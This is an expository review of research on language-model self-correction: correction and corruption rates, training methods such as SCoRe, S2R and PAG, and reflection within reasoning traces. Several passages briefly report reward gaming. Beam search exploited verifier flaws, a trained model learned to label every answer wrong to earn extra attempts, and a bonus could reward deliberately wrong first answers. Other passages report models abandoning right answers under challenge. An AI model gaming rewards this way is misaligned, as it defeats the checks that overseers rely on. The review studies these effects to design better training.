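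The researchers chose a split using half of the problems in each group and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. This is sound practice because it avoids testing a split on the same problems used to choose it, but each choice was based on only about 50 problems.

Later work has supported some of these findings better than others. Parallel sampling's lead on hard coding problems in later experiments fits the result for harder problems. The premise that prompting alone does not produce useful revision has aged less well, since the newer models in the previous section made large gains on satisfiability problems from a prompt. (The paper predicted that future models would revise better without special training.)

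The difficulty groups are also out of date, since many problems that were hard for PaLM 2-S* are easy for newer models such as Qwen2.5-72B. The benefit of long chains also depended on how the model was trained. When Snell and colleagues used a simple form of reinforcement learning to train another version on the model's own successful chains, additional revisions substantially lowered its accuracy.

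### Arithmetic at five depths

Reitich's nested arithmetic problems give tighter control over difficulty because a program generates them. Each of the five depths had 300 problems, in three batches. Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solved them alone, then again after reading the other's worked solutions. Neither model was asked to criticise any solution, so the experiment measures how a model responds to outside help of varying quality rather than self-critique.

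The table gives the results in percent. Reitich plots the correction and corruption rates for this operation without listing them by depth, but the accuracies put limits on them. At depth 4, for example, Llama went from 243 right answers to 143, so it must have corrupted at least 100. It corrupted at most 157, because it had only 57 wrong answers to correct. The last column is an estimate derived from the published forecasts and their errors.

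| Depth | Llama alone | Mistral alone | Llama after reading Mistral | Llama's corruption rate, γ | Mistral after reading Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 1.4 to 7.0 | about 95 |
| 2 | 93.7 | 30.0 | 83.7 | 10.7 to 17.4 | about 94 |
| 3 | 86.3 | 17.7 | 65.0 | 24.7 to 40.5 | about 88 |
| 4 | 81.0 | 11.3 | 47.7 | 41.2 to 64.6 | about 82 |
| 5 | 69.0 | 13.7 | 34.7 | 49.8 to 94.7 | about 70 |

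Llama's accuracy loss grew from 1.3 points at depth 1 to 34.3 at depth 5 because its corruption rate rose steeply. If its rates had been the same at every depth, it would have lost the most accuracy on the easiest problems, where it had the most right answers to lose. The corruption rate probably rose because Llama often followed the Mistral solutions it was given as help, which were nearly always right at depth 1 and nearly always wrong at depths 4 and 5.

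Llama's solutions did help Mistral. After reading them, Mistral was about as accurate as Llama at every depth, which suggests that it mostly adopted Llama's answers. Its correction rate fell from at least 90% at depth 2 to at most about 81% at depth 5, the deepest level.

Because of these differences, correction and corruption rates pooled over all depths give poor predictions for a test with a different mix of depths. For Mistral, the pooled correction rate was about 82% and the pooled corruption rate about 7%. These rates gave a predicted accuracy of about 84% at each of depths 3, 4 and 5, but actual accuracy fell from about 88% at depth 3 to 70% at depth 5. In all three batches, the pooled prediction was too low at depths 1 to 3 and too high at depth 5, where it missed by 10.5 to 16.3 points. On a test with equal numbers of problems at each depth, these errors cancelled to leave an average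 miss of 0.8 points, but they would not cancel on a test of only depth-5 problems.

Using a separate rate for each depth helps, but each rate is estimated from fewer answers. Mistral got only 22 of the 300 depth-1 problems wrong, so its correction rate there is very uncertain. Even with separate rates, one forecast at depth 4 was off by 14.2 points.

Reitich also had Llama read its own worked solutions, which is the closest of these tests to self-correction. Accuracy fell in every batch, by 1.6 to 2.6 points from a baseline of about 85%. Llama corrected 3.5% to 10.4% of its wrong answers and made 2.9% to 4.8% of its right answers wrong.

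### Do stronger models make harder mistakes?

High baseline accuracy makes a gain difficult even if the correction rate stays the same. Stronger models may also correct a smaller share of their mistakes, a pattern that Li reported in December 2025 and called the "accuracy-correction paradox". The full results cover three models.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
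| Baseline accuracy | 94.0% | 70.4% | 66.4% |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 148 | 168 |
| Recognised as wrong | 17 (56.7%) | 15 (10.1%) | 137 (81.5%) |
| Corrected after one request | 5 (16.7%) | 43 (29.1%) | 45 (26.8%) |
| Corrected with a hint about where the error was | 8 (26.7%) | 19 (12.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Corrected within three rounds | 6 (20.0%) | 90 (60.8%) | 114 (67.9%) |

The results from a single request are weak evidence for the paradox. Claude and GPT-3.5 together corrected 27.8% of their errors, and a model with that rate would correct five or fewer of 30 errors about 12% of the time by chance. Claude was also more accurate than GPT-3.5 and corrected a slightly larger share of its errors, which goes against the pattern.

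The results after three rounds are much harder to attribute to chance. DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors, compared with about 65% for the other two models combined. Something about those 30 answers made them hard to correct, even with repeated attempts.

Li attributes this to the type of mistake. When the models labelled their own errors, 62% of GPT-3.5's were calculation slips, which are easy to fix on a second pass. For DeepSeek the figure was 22%, and the rest were faulty logic or misreadings of the problem. Claude doesn't fit this explanation well. Only 37% of its errors were calculation slips, yet after one request it corrected at least as large a share of its errors as GPT-3.5 did.

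The labels are also questionable. Claude failed to recognise 90% of its errors as errors, so its account of what went wrong deserves little trust. DeepSeek's percentages cannot come from all 30 of its errors, because 44% were labelled as misreadings and no whole number out of 30 rounds to 44%. The percentages fit a sample of nine errors, divided into four, three and two.

A simpler explanation is that a strong model has already solved most of the problems it can, so its remaining errors are mostly on problems it rarely solves. A weaker model's errors include many problems it would get right on another try. A fresh attempt would fix half of the errors on problems with a 50% solve rate, but only one in 20 on problems with a 5% solve rate. The paradox could therefore appear even if the models were equally good at revising. Mistakes in the answer key would add to it, since revision can't fix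 them and they would make up a larger share of a strong model's few "errors".

Giving GPT-3.5 the 30 problems that DeepSeek failed would test this. If GPT-3.5 also failed to correct its answers to them, the problems themselves would be the obstacle. Comparing each revision with a fresh attempt by the same model would be another test, but Li ran neither. The experiment also retested only wrong answers, so it gives no corruption rates and cannot show which model would gain overall.

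### Failing to recognise an error and failing to fix it

On very hard problems, a model may accept a wrong answer, or reject it but fail to find a better one. Li's counts contain signs of both. DeepSeek recognised 17 of its 30 errors in a separate test but corrected only five after one request, so it left at least 12 of the recognised errors uncorrected. Claude recognised 15 errors but corrected 43, so at least 28 of its corrections were to answers it had accepted as correct in the separate test. It probably fixed many of these by solving the problem again, without finding the mistake.

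GPT-3.5's high recognition rate is hard to interpret because a model that called every answer wrong would score 100%, and Li did not report how often the models rejected right answers.

In the second step, hints about the location of an error lowered the correction rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude. The models generated these hints themselves, and the hints could point to the wrong place. The abstract says that they hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from five to eight.

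### Is there a peak at medium difficulty?

Revision probably helps most on problems of intermediate difficulty, because easy problems leave little to correct and models can't correct much on very hard ones. A simple calculation supports this, under strong assumptions. If a model makes two independent attempts at a problem with solve rate s, the chance that the first is wrong and the second right is s(1 − s), which is highest when s = 1/2. The reverse is equally likely, so always returning the second attempt gains nothing at any difficulty.

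A perfect verifier changes this by keeping the first answer when it is correct and switching only when it is wrong. The gain is then s(1 − s), where s is the solve rate. It peaks at 25 percentage points when the solve rate is 50%, and falls to 9 points at 90% and about 1 point at 1%.

But the solve rate at which retrying helps most falls as the budget grows. With N attempts at a problem with solve rate s, the gain over a single attempt is 1 − (1 − s)^N − s. This gain is largest at a solve rate of about 37% for four attempts and about 6% for 64. A large budget can therefore help most on problems that are too hard to gain much from one retry. Real verifiers also make mistakes, and rejecting correct answers does the most harm on easy problems, where most answers are right.

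In experiments by Snell and colleagues, the clearest peak in gains at middle difficulty came from beam search, which uses a verifier to guide the model but doesn't revise finished answers. The model wrote solutions one step at a time, and the verifier scored the partial solutions so that only the most promising were continued. Beam search was consistently better than choosing the best of several complete answers on the third and fourth of the five difficulty groups. On the easiest two, it got worse with more computation, apparently because the search found solutions that exploited flaws in the verifier. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

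Mistral's gains from reading Llama's solutions also peaked at middle depths. They were about 3 points at depth 1, 64 at depth 2, 70 at depths 3 and 4, and 56 at depth 5. At depth 1 Mistral had few errors to correct, and at depth 5 Llama's solutions were more often wrong. With solutions from a more accurate model, the gains would probably have peaked at a greater depth.

Reitich found a faint version of the pattern on GSM8K, where another model, Qwen 2.5, chose between two of Llama's answers. He grouped the problems by the number of sentences in the question. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points for the shortest questions, 1.8 for those with four sentences and 5.0 for those with five, then fell by 2.2 for the longest. The drop is three questions out of 134, and he picked sentence count after comparing six possible features, so this is weak evidence for a peak.

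None of these three papers tested a current reasoning model. Stav and colleagues included some newer models in their 2026 experiments, but they reported gains by task and model rather than by problem solve rate. On satisfiability problems, gains shrank steadily as baseline accuracy rose, though no model had a baseline low enough to show what happens on very hard problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model with a baseline of 16.5% gained more than models with lower or higher baselines. Both the model and the difficulty vary in these comparisons, so they can't isolate the effect of either.

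Across the 23 puzzle types, the correlation between baseline accuracy and gain is near zero. This could mean that difficulty has no effect on the gain, or that the gain peaks at medium difficulty, since a rise over one half of the range and a fall over the other would cancel out. Telling the two apart would require counting a single model's corrections and corruptions at each level of difficulty. Difficulty would have to be measured on separate attempts, because sorting problems by the answer being revised creates false gains.

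## Training a model to correct itself

Prompting a model to recheck its answer relies on whatever checking skill it already has. Training can target that skill directly, most simply with examples of mistakes followed by corrections. Snell and colleagues' model, trained this way, still changed about 38% of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had no training examples of keeping a right answer. Adding such examples to fix this can stop the model from correcting anything.

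### Why imitating corrections fails

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried several sets of examples on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. The model solved a MATH problem, then was told that there might be an error and that it should correct any error and rewrite the solution.

The paper that introduced SCoRe also tested two ways of fine-tuning a model to correct itself. STaR trains the model only on cases in which its second answer corrected its first. Pair-SFT trains it on wrong answers, each followed by a right answer to the same problem. The paper also tested both methods with added examples of a right answer followed by another right answer. The table gives results on 500 test problems in percent, with the paper's counts converted to c and γ. Its last row is SCoRe, which was developed in response to the results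 of the other methods.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |

Training on STaR's successful corrections taught the model to change its answers but not when to change them. Adding examples in which both the first and second answers were right cut the corruption rate from 35.4% to 4.1%, but halved the correction rate. With Pair-SFT, the same addition produced a model that neither corrected nor corrupted any answers. Kumar and colleagues use the term "behaviour collapse" for when a model learns to repeat its first answer with few or no changes.

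The other failure is distribution shift. The examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but training changes which mistakes it makes. During Pair-SFT, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. On code, Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the trained model revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

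Training a separate verifier by imitation can fail for the same reason. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), training the verifier to imitate good critiques did not improve a loop of checking and rewriting, but training it on critiques it wrote itself did.

### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, a program assigns rewards by comparing them with an answer key, and training makes the rewarded text more likely. The model therefore practises on its current mistakes, which addresses distribution shift. SCoRe needs the answer key only during training.

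A model trained with reinforcement learning can still fail to learn self-correction, because it earns full reward on the training problems whether it corrects a wrong first answer or gets the first answer right and repeats it. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow.

SCoRe's first stage blocks the shortcut by rewarding a correct second attempt and penalising the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. The penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. On MATH, it was ten times as strong as the general penalty that limits how much training can change the model. Since the first attempts keep their original mistakes, the model can increase its reward only by improving the second.

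The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r1 and r2 are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

r2 + α(r2 − r1)

where α was 10. Correcting a wrong answer earns 11 and spoiling a right one costs 10. Keeping a right answer earns 1, and staying wrong earns 0. Whatever the first answer was, a right second answer is worth 11 more than a wrong one, compared with 1 more without the bonus. On average, then, the bonus acts mainly as a much heavier weight on the second attempt.

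Such a bonus could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong and then correct it. If the rewards for both attempts are added together, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11, while two right answers earn only 2. SCoRe avoids this by crediting the first attempt only with its own reward, so a wrong first answer gets no credit for the later correction.

### How much SCoRe's second attempt added

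After SCoRe training, the model corrected 29 wrong answers on its second attempt at MATH problems and changed seven right answers to wrong ones, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. In one correction, the model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first calculated the product as 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced 8 with 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7, then multiplied and correctly got 3.

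The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the difference between SCoRe, whose accuracy rose 4.4 points between attempts, and the original model, whose accuracy fell 11.2 points. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The original model's loss also depended on the prompt, since it lost only 1.0 point with Self-Refine.

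SCoRe's second answers were 11.8 points more accurate than the original model's first answers. Better first attempts accounted for 7.4 points of that gain, and revision for 4.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning for a single answer reached 61.8%, so SCoRe's final 64.4% was only 2.6 points higher and required a second answer.

Revision contributed more on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. Before training, accuracy rose from 53.7% on the first attempt to 56.7% on the second. After training, it rose from 52.4% to 64.6%. First-attempt accuracy fell slightly with training, so all of the improvement came from the second attempt. The correction rate rose from about 17% to 32%, and the corruption rate fell from about 9% to 6%. In one example, the model had to write a program that counts the even and odd digits of a number. Its first version would have failed on −12 because it treated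 the minus sign as a digit, and its second version removed the sign first.

SCoRe's first stage and its bonus both seemed to help on MATH. The gain between attempts was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.2 without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Each difference amounts to about ten problems, so the evidence for either feature is weak.

SCoRe is now mainly of historical interest, because its models predate today's reasoning models and it trained them to revise only once. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning could lead a model to check its work and backtrack within a single reasoning trace, without a second prompt. Other researchers kept the separate attempts but trained the model to judge its answer before revising it.

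### S2R's rise from 51.0% to 81.6%

In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between solving and checking in one output, and to stop when a check accepts the answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they built 3,111 examples for the initial training from MATH problems. Each example contained up to three of the model's own wrong attempts, each followed by a check rejecting it, and then a correct attempt followed by a check accepting it. Examples from harder problems had more wrong attempts. GPT-4 wrote the checks, with instructions to check each answer without solving the problem again, for instance by substituting the answer into the question.

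After fine-tuning on these examples, they tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. Outcome-level training rewarded the whole output if its last answer was right. Process-level training rewarded each correct attempt and each check with a correct verdict.

Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51.0% to 81.6% before any reinforcement learning. Process-level reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 83.4%, and outcome-level reinforcement learning to 84.4%.

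Ma and colleagues do not list first-attempt accuracy, but it can be inferred from their correction and corruption rates. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected 6.52% of its wrong answers and corrupted 1.96% of its right ones. Those percentages match 6 out of 92 and 8 out of 408, which implies that the model first answered 408 of 500 problems correctly, or 81.6%. The same method gives the first-attempt accuracy in the other rows below.

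| Model and training | Right at first | Corrected | Corrupted | Final accuracy from these counts | Final accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, examples only | 408 (81.6%) | 6 | 8 | 81.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, process-level | 410 (82.0%) | 11 | 6 | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, outcome-level | 412 (82.4%) | 12 | 4 | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, examples only | 285 (57.0%) | 43 | 24 | 60.8% | 61.2% |
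| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, process-level | 297 (59.4%) | 45 | 16 | 65.2% | 65.4% |

The reconstructed scores are one or two problems below the reported ones, but that hardly affects the conclusion that essentially all of the rise to 81.6% came from better first attempts. Self-correction fixed six wrong answers and made eight correct ones wrong.

The rise was probably large because the starting point was low. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had not been trained to follow instructions, and the developer's instruction-trained version scored 83.2%. Fine-tuning the base model on the same amount of long reasoning from another model gave 80.2%.

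Outcome-level reinforcement learning improved self-correction from a net loss of two problems to a net gain of eight. That gain accounts for 1.6 points of the total 33-point rise, and it could still be due to chance, since the model corrected only 12 wrong answers and changed four right answers to wrong ones. The weaker Qwen2-7B-Instruct benefited more, with a net gain of 29 problems, or 5.8 points, after process-level training, on top of an 8.2-point rise in first-attempt accuracy.

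Outcome-level training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's final accuracy by 6.3 points on level 4 of MATH's five difficulty levels, the largest gain on any level. It made no difference on levels 1 and 2, where accuracy was already above 90%. This pattern resembles the peak at medium difficulty discussed in the previous section, but Llama-3.1-8B improved most on level 1, the easiest.

One of the paper's demonstrations shows a weakness of learned checking on true-or-false questions, where repeated rejection will eventually push a model to the other answer, whatever the quality of the reasoning. The model was asked whether a dollar store sells chlorine, given that such stores sell bleach and that chlorine in water makes bleach. It answered "False", and the check's output described this as "not necessarily incorrect" but then rejected it. After a second "False" was also rejected, the model answered "True",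 which the check accepted.

### First and final accuracy in later work

In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained models to check their first answer and rewrite it only if the check found an error. They reported first-attempt and final accuracy separately, averaged over 32 runs, and compared PAG with their own version of SCoRe. The table gives both accuracies in percent. The four tests in the last column are MATH, two years of AIME (an American mathematics competition) and a set of university-level problems.

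| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | Llama-3-8B, MATH | Qwen2.5-7B, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| One attempt | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Two attempts, no special measures | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

PAG had the highest final accuracy in each column, but most of its improvement again came from the first attempt. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose by 12.0 points, 9.0 from the first attempt and 3.0 from revision. SCoRe did no better than plain two-attempt training on the two smaller comparisons, which casts some doubt on the value of its extra stage. However, Google had not released SCoRe's code, so the re-implementation may differ from the original.

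PAG improved the checking step far more than the final score. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B rejected just 4.4% of its wrong answers. After training, it rejected 65.8% of them and only 8.8% of its right answers. Finding errors was then no longer the model's main obstacle. Its net gain of 3.0 points means it repaired only about 12% to 34% of the wrong answers it rejected, depending on how many right answers it made wrong.

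In work by Jiang and colleagues, when rewards for the second answer also counted towards the check, the model learned to call every answer wrong, since that always gave it another attempt. They prevented this by rewarding each step only for its own result. Adding SCoRe's improvement bonus raised final accuracy only in combination with a separate scaling of the rewards for checking and solving, and then only from 64.7% to 65.2%. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, found a related problem when a verifier reports failure after each attempt. Weighting attempts simply by whether they passed biases training away from the goal of succeeding by the last attempt.

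Training a model to check its answers can also make it better at solving problems. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to judge their own answers became about as accurate at solving problems as models trained only to solve them. In *Trust, But Verify* (2025), training a small model on both tasks improved its solving by 3.7% and its checking by 33.4%. A rise in final accuracy after a model is trained to check its answers is therefore weak evidence that it corrects more of them at test time.

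Newer methods build training examples from the model's current mistakes. In *Learning from Your Own Mistakes*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) take a wrong attempt up to the point of failure and have the model add a diagnosis and a correction. One of the model's correct attempts at the same problem guides this step. They report that the model got better at both solving problems on the first pass and correcting errors.

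The benefit may be smaller for recent models. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trained models to prefer right reasoning steps to wrong ones, then to flag and fix wrong steps. On MATH, the first stage raised Qwen3-8B from 72.9% to 73.4%, and the correction stage added 0.1 points. The researchers suggest recent models gain less because they already correct themselves more often. They also measure how often a solution ends up right when the model corrects itself, but some of those solutions would have been right anyway, so we can't tell from this rate whether even that small gain came from correction.

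### Keeping a right answer under challenge

Models trained with SCoRe rarely change right answers to wrong ones when revising their work on MATH, but they often do when challenged with a wrong argument. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on 327 questions, replaying each model's answer to 17 challengers, most of them other models. When the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended with the right answer 53.3% of the time and Gemma only 25.1%. Training for accuracy, including with SCoRe, improved the models' first answers, but they still gave up right answers at close to the original rate.

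An alternative training method has the model argue against its own answer, right or wrong, then judge the argument and answer again. The reward includes equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for keeping a wrong answer when the opposing argument reached the right one. When 11 leading models challenged the trained models' answers, the share of right answers abandoned was on average 25.3 percentage points lower for Qwen3-8B and 36.1 points lower for Gemma than with the other training methods. A challenge from another model brings in outside information, so this test is harder than intrinsic self-correction.

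## Second thoughts inside a single reasoning trace

In most of the experiments so far, the model reconsidered its answer because of something external, such as an instruction or a user's challenge. Reasoning models also go back over their work unprompted, within the reasoning trace. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention to this behavior with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding correct answers and the required format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the model's responses grew longer and more accurate during training, and that it began to reconsider what it had already written. At an intermediate stage, it interrupted a solution with "That's an aha moment I can flag here" (quoted in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). DeepSeek's researchers adopted the phrase, and "aha moment" became the usual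 name for a sudden reconsideration in a reasoning trace.

Length, accuracy and reconsideration all rose together in this episode, but that pattern cannot show that one caused another. The episode still encouraged the belief that much of reasoning models' accuracy comes from catching their own mistakes. Later models may write some of their "wait"s in imitation of their training data. DeepSeek, for instance, trained DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of examples of conversational thinking before the model's main reinforcement learning.

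### After the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the belief by splitting each reasoning trace at its first candidate answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from five mathematics tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (an easier American competition), OlympiadBench and MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH).

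A separate language model read each problem and the numbered lines of the trace. It marked every line that gave an answer to the question or left only a trivial step to reach one. A program then scored the marked answers. People checked 426 of these marks in 100 traces and accepted 94% of them. Changing the marking model or its prompt hardly changed which line was marked as the first answer.

Over 90% of the reflections confirmed the model's existing answer, right or wrong. Changes from wrong to right usually made up less than 2% of reflections. This held for every model and every test.

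Those percentages make correction look rarer than it is, because a trace can confirm the same answer many times. Suppose ten traces each contain six candidate answers, which means five reflections after the first answer. If only one trace corrects its answer, and does so once, 10% of the traces contain a correction but only 2% of the reflections (one in 50) are corrections. Many of the other traces also had nothing to correct because their first answer was right.

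Averaged over the five tests, reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens. The models had therefore reached most of their final accuracy by their first answer.

Kang and colleagues also stopped one model, Qwen3-8B, as soon as it reached a first answer, using a small model they had trained to detect answers. The table lists the tests from highest to lowest accuracy. The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, shows the net share of errors that disappeared when Qwen3-8B continued past its first answer.

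| | Stopped at first answer | Allowed to continue | Extra tokens | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 2,843 | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 4,847 | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 5,445 | 19% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 4,154 | 14% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 5,334 | 17% |

Accuracy was higher on every test when the model continued, so its reflections helped somewhat. They removed more than half of the errors on MATH-500, though that is only 15 problems, each attempted once. They removed a smaller share on the harder tests, but the error rate there was higher to begin with, so the gain in percentage points was largest on AIME 2025.

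Stopping a model this way may exaggerate the benefit of reflection. Partway through its reasoning, a model can write a tentative answer that it would not have submitted as final, and the small model may sometimes have misidentified an intermediate result as an answer.

### More reflection on easier problems

On easier tests, the eight models gave their first answer earlier in the trace and produced more candidate answers per trace than on harder tests. Kang and colleagues conclude that models reflect more on easier problems, where they need it less.

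Qwen3-8B checked its answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones, and the checking took up a larger share of the trace. About half of its tokens on MATH-500 came after its first answer, compared with 23% on AIME 2025, which is harder. But its traces on AIME 2025 were four times as long, so it still wrote nearly twice as many tokens after its first answer there.

The table also shows that second thoughts do not always hurt accuracy on easy problems. Qwen3-8B's reflections on MATH-500 took a lot of compute but did not lower its accuracy. At a baseline accuracy of 94.4%, the correction rate must be nearly 17 times the corruption rate to break even, and the model met that threshold.

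Kang and colleagues tried to save tokens by predicting, from the question alone, which problems would benefit from reflection. They let the model continue as far as a third candidate answer on those problems and stopped it at the first on the rest. Compared with unrestricted thinking, this used 24.5% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Always stopping at the first answer used 29.9% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

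Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found, in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, that when a reflection merely affirmed earlier work, the model had usually given its first word a fairly low probability. When they made the model write again from the same point, it often continued the solution without reflecting. They therefore blocked "wait" only when its probability fell below a threshold, which shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7% at nearly the same accuracy. The models could still start a reflection with another word, which probably preserved some of the useful ones.

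### Training on longer reflections

Models trained on long, reflective traces do much better, which is surprising if reflection adds so little. To investigate this, Kang and colleagues took traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on these sets. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the shortest traces covered 6,754 problems and the one with the longest only 3,405.

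Training on the longest traces gave the higher accuracy, by 4.05 points on average. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3, even though the models also learned to write 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace after the first answer.

Kang and colleagues suggest that a trace with many reflections helps the model solve new problems because it shows several routes to the same answer. They did not test this explanation directly. To qualify, the traces had to repeat the right answer many times, so they were mostly confirmations and could not have taught the model much about fixing mistakes.

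A second test addressed that weakness. For each of 6,000 problems, the researchers had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and another that only confirmed a right one. They varied the share of corrective traces in the training set from none to all. Training on more corrective traces did not make the models better at correcting. The chance that a wrong candidate answer would be followed by a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend in either.

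Reinforcement learning also raised first-answer accuracy much more than it raised the contribution of reflection. The gains were 7.7 and 0.1 points in a 7-billion-parameter model, and 4.6 and 0.3 points in a 32-billion-parameter model. In the S2R and PAG results in the previous section, most of the improvement also came in the first attempt.

These figures cover only changes made after a complete answer. A model that fixes a wrong sign halfway through a derivation, before reaching an answer, has also corrected itself, but this method counts the fix as part of the first attempt. Such fixes may partly explain why the first answer is so good.

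### Changes of strategy in a million traces

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of mind anywhere in the trace. They trained small models with the type of reinforcement learning used for DeepSeek-R1 and saved copies throughout training. Qwen2.5-1.5B worked on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them. Two larger models did only the mathematics. Each copy made eight attempts per problem at each of four levels of randomness, for a total of just over a million traces.

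A trace counted as containing a shift if it included a phrase of reconsideration, such as "wait", "hold on" or "this fails because", and GPT-4o then judged that the model had materially revised its plan, for instance by rejecting a hypothesis or switching methods. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority human label on 18 of 20 examples, although pairs of human annotators agreed only 70% of the time.

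By this definition, 6.31% of the traces contained a shift. The table gives the shares and accuracies in percent, including those for two well-known models that the researchers tested but did not train.

| | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2 | 9.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 2.7 | 32.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
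| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 1.5 | 66.1 | 28.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 5.0 | 45.7 | 28.2 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 2.5 | 65.8 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH-500 | 5.0 | 54.3 | 20.4 |

On mathematics problems, every model was much less accurate in traces with a shift than in those without. This is better evidence than the combined results for all three tasks, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. The combined figures are misleading because about 83% of that model's shifts were on Rush Hour puzzles, which it almost never solved.

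Crosswords seem to be an exception, but the prompt makes that result hard to interpret. The model was prompted to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" if a check failed, with the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish" (INSOLE) as an illustration. The same clue appears among the paper's examples of successful shifts. The model's trace closely follows the prompt, even using the same label for the wrong path, so at least some of the apparent insight was copied.

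The researchers also set a stricter test for an aha moment. Earlier copies of the model had to fail on the problem almost every time and rarely shift, and the current copy had to be more accurate on attempts with a shift than on its attempts overall. Under the test's best-performing settings, fewer than 1% of the pairings of a mathematics problem with a model copy qualified.

One problem asked for the minimum of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d when four positive numbers add up to 1. In one of eight attempts, the model got infinity, wrote "Instead, let's consider another strategy", and reached the correct answer, 64. This was the only attempt in which the model changed strategy, and the only correct one. A single success could be due to insight or luck.

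### Why lower accuracy does not mean harm

Models mostly change strategy when something has gone wrong, and those traces are more likely to end in a wrong answer whatever the model does next. A correlation between strategy changes and wrong answers therefore doesn't show that changing strategy makes models less accurate.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. In 60 it makes no mistakes and gets the right answer. In 20 it makes a mistake, doesn't notice, and gets the wrong answer. In the other 20 it notices its mistake and changes strategy, which leads to the right answer in five. Only 25% of the attempts with a change of strategy are right, compared with 75% of those without one, even though changing strategy raises the total from 60 right answers to 65.

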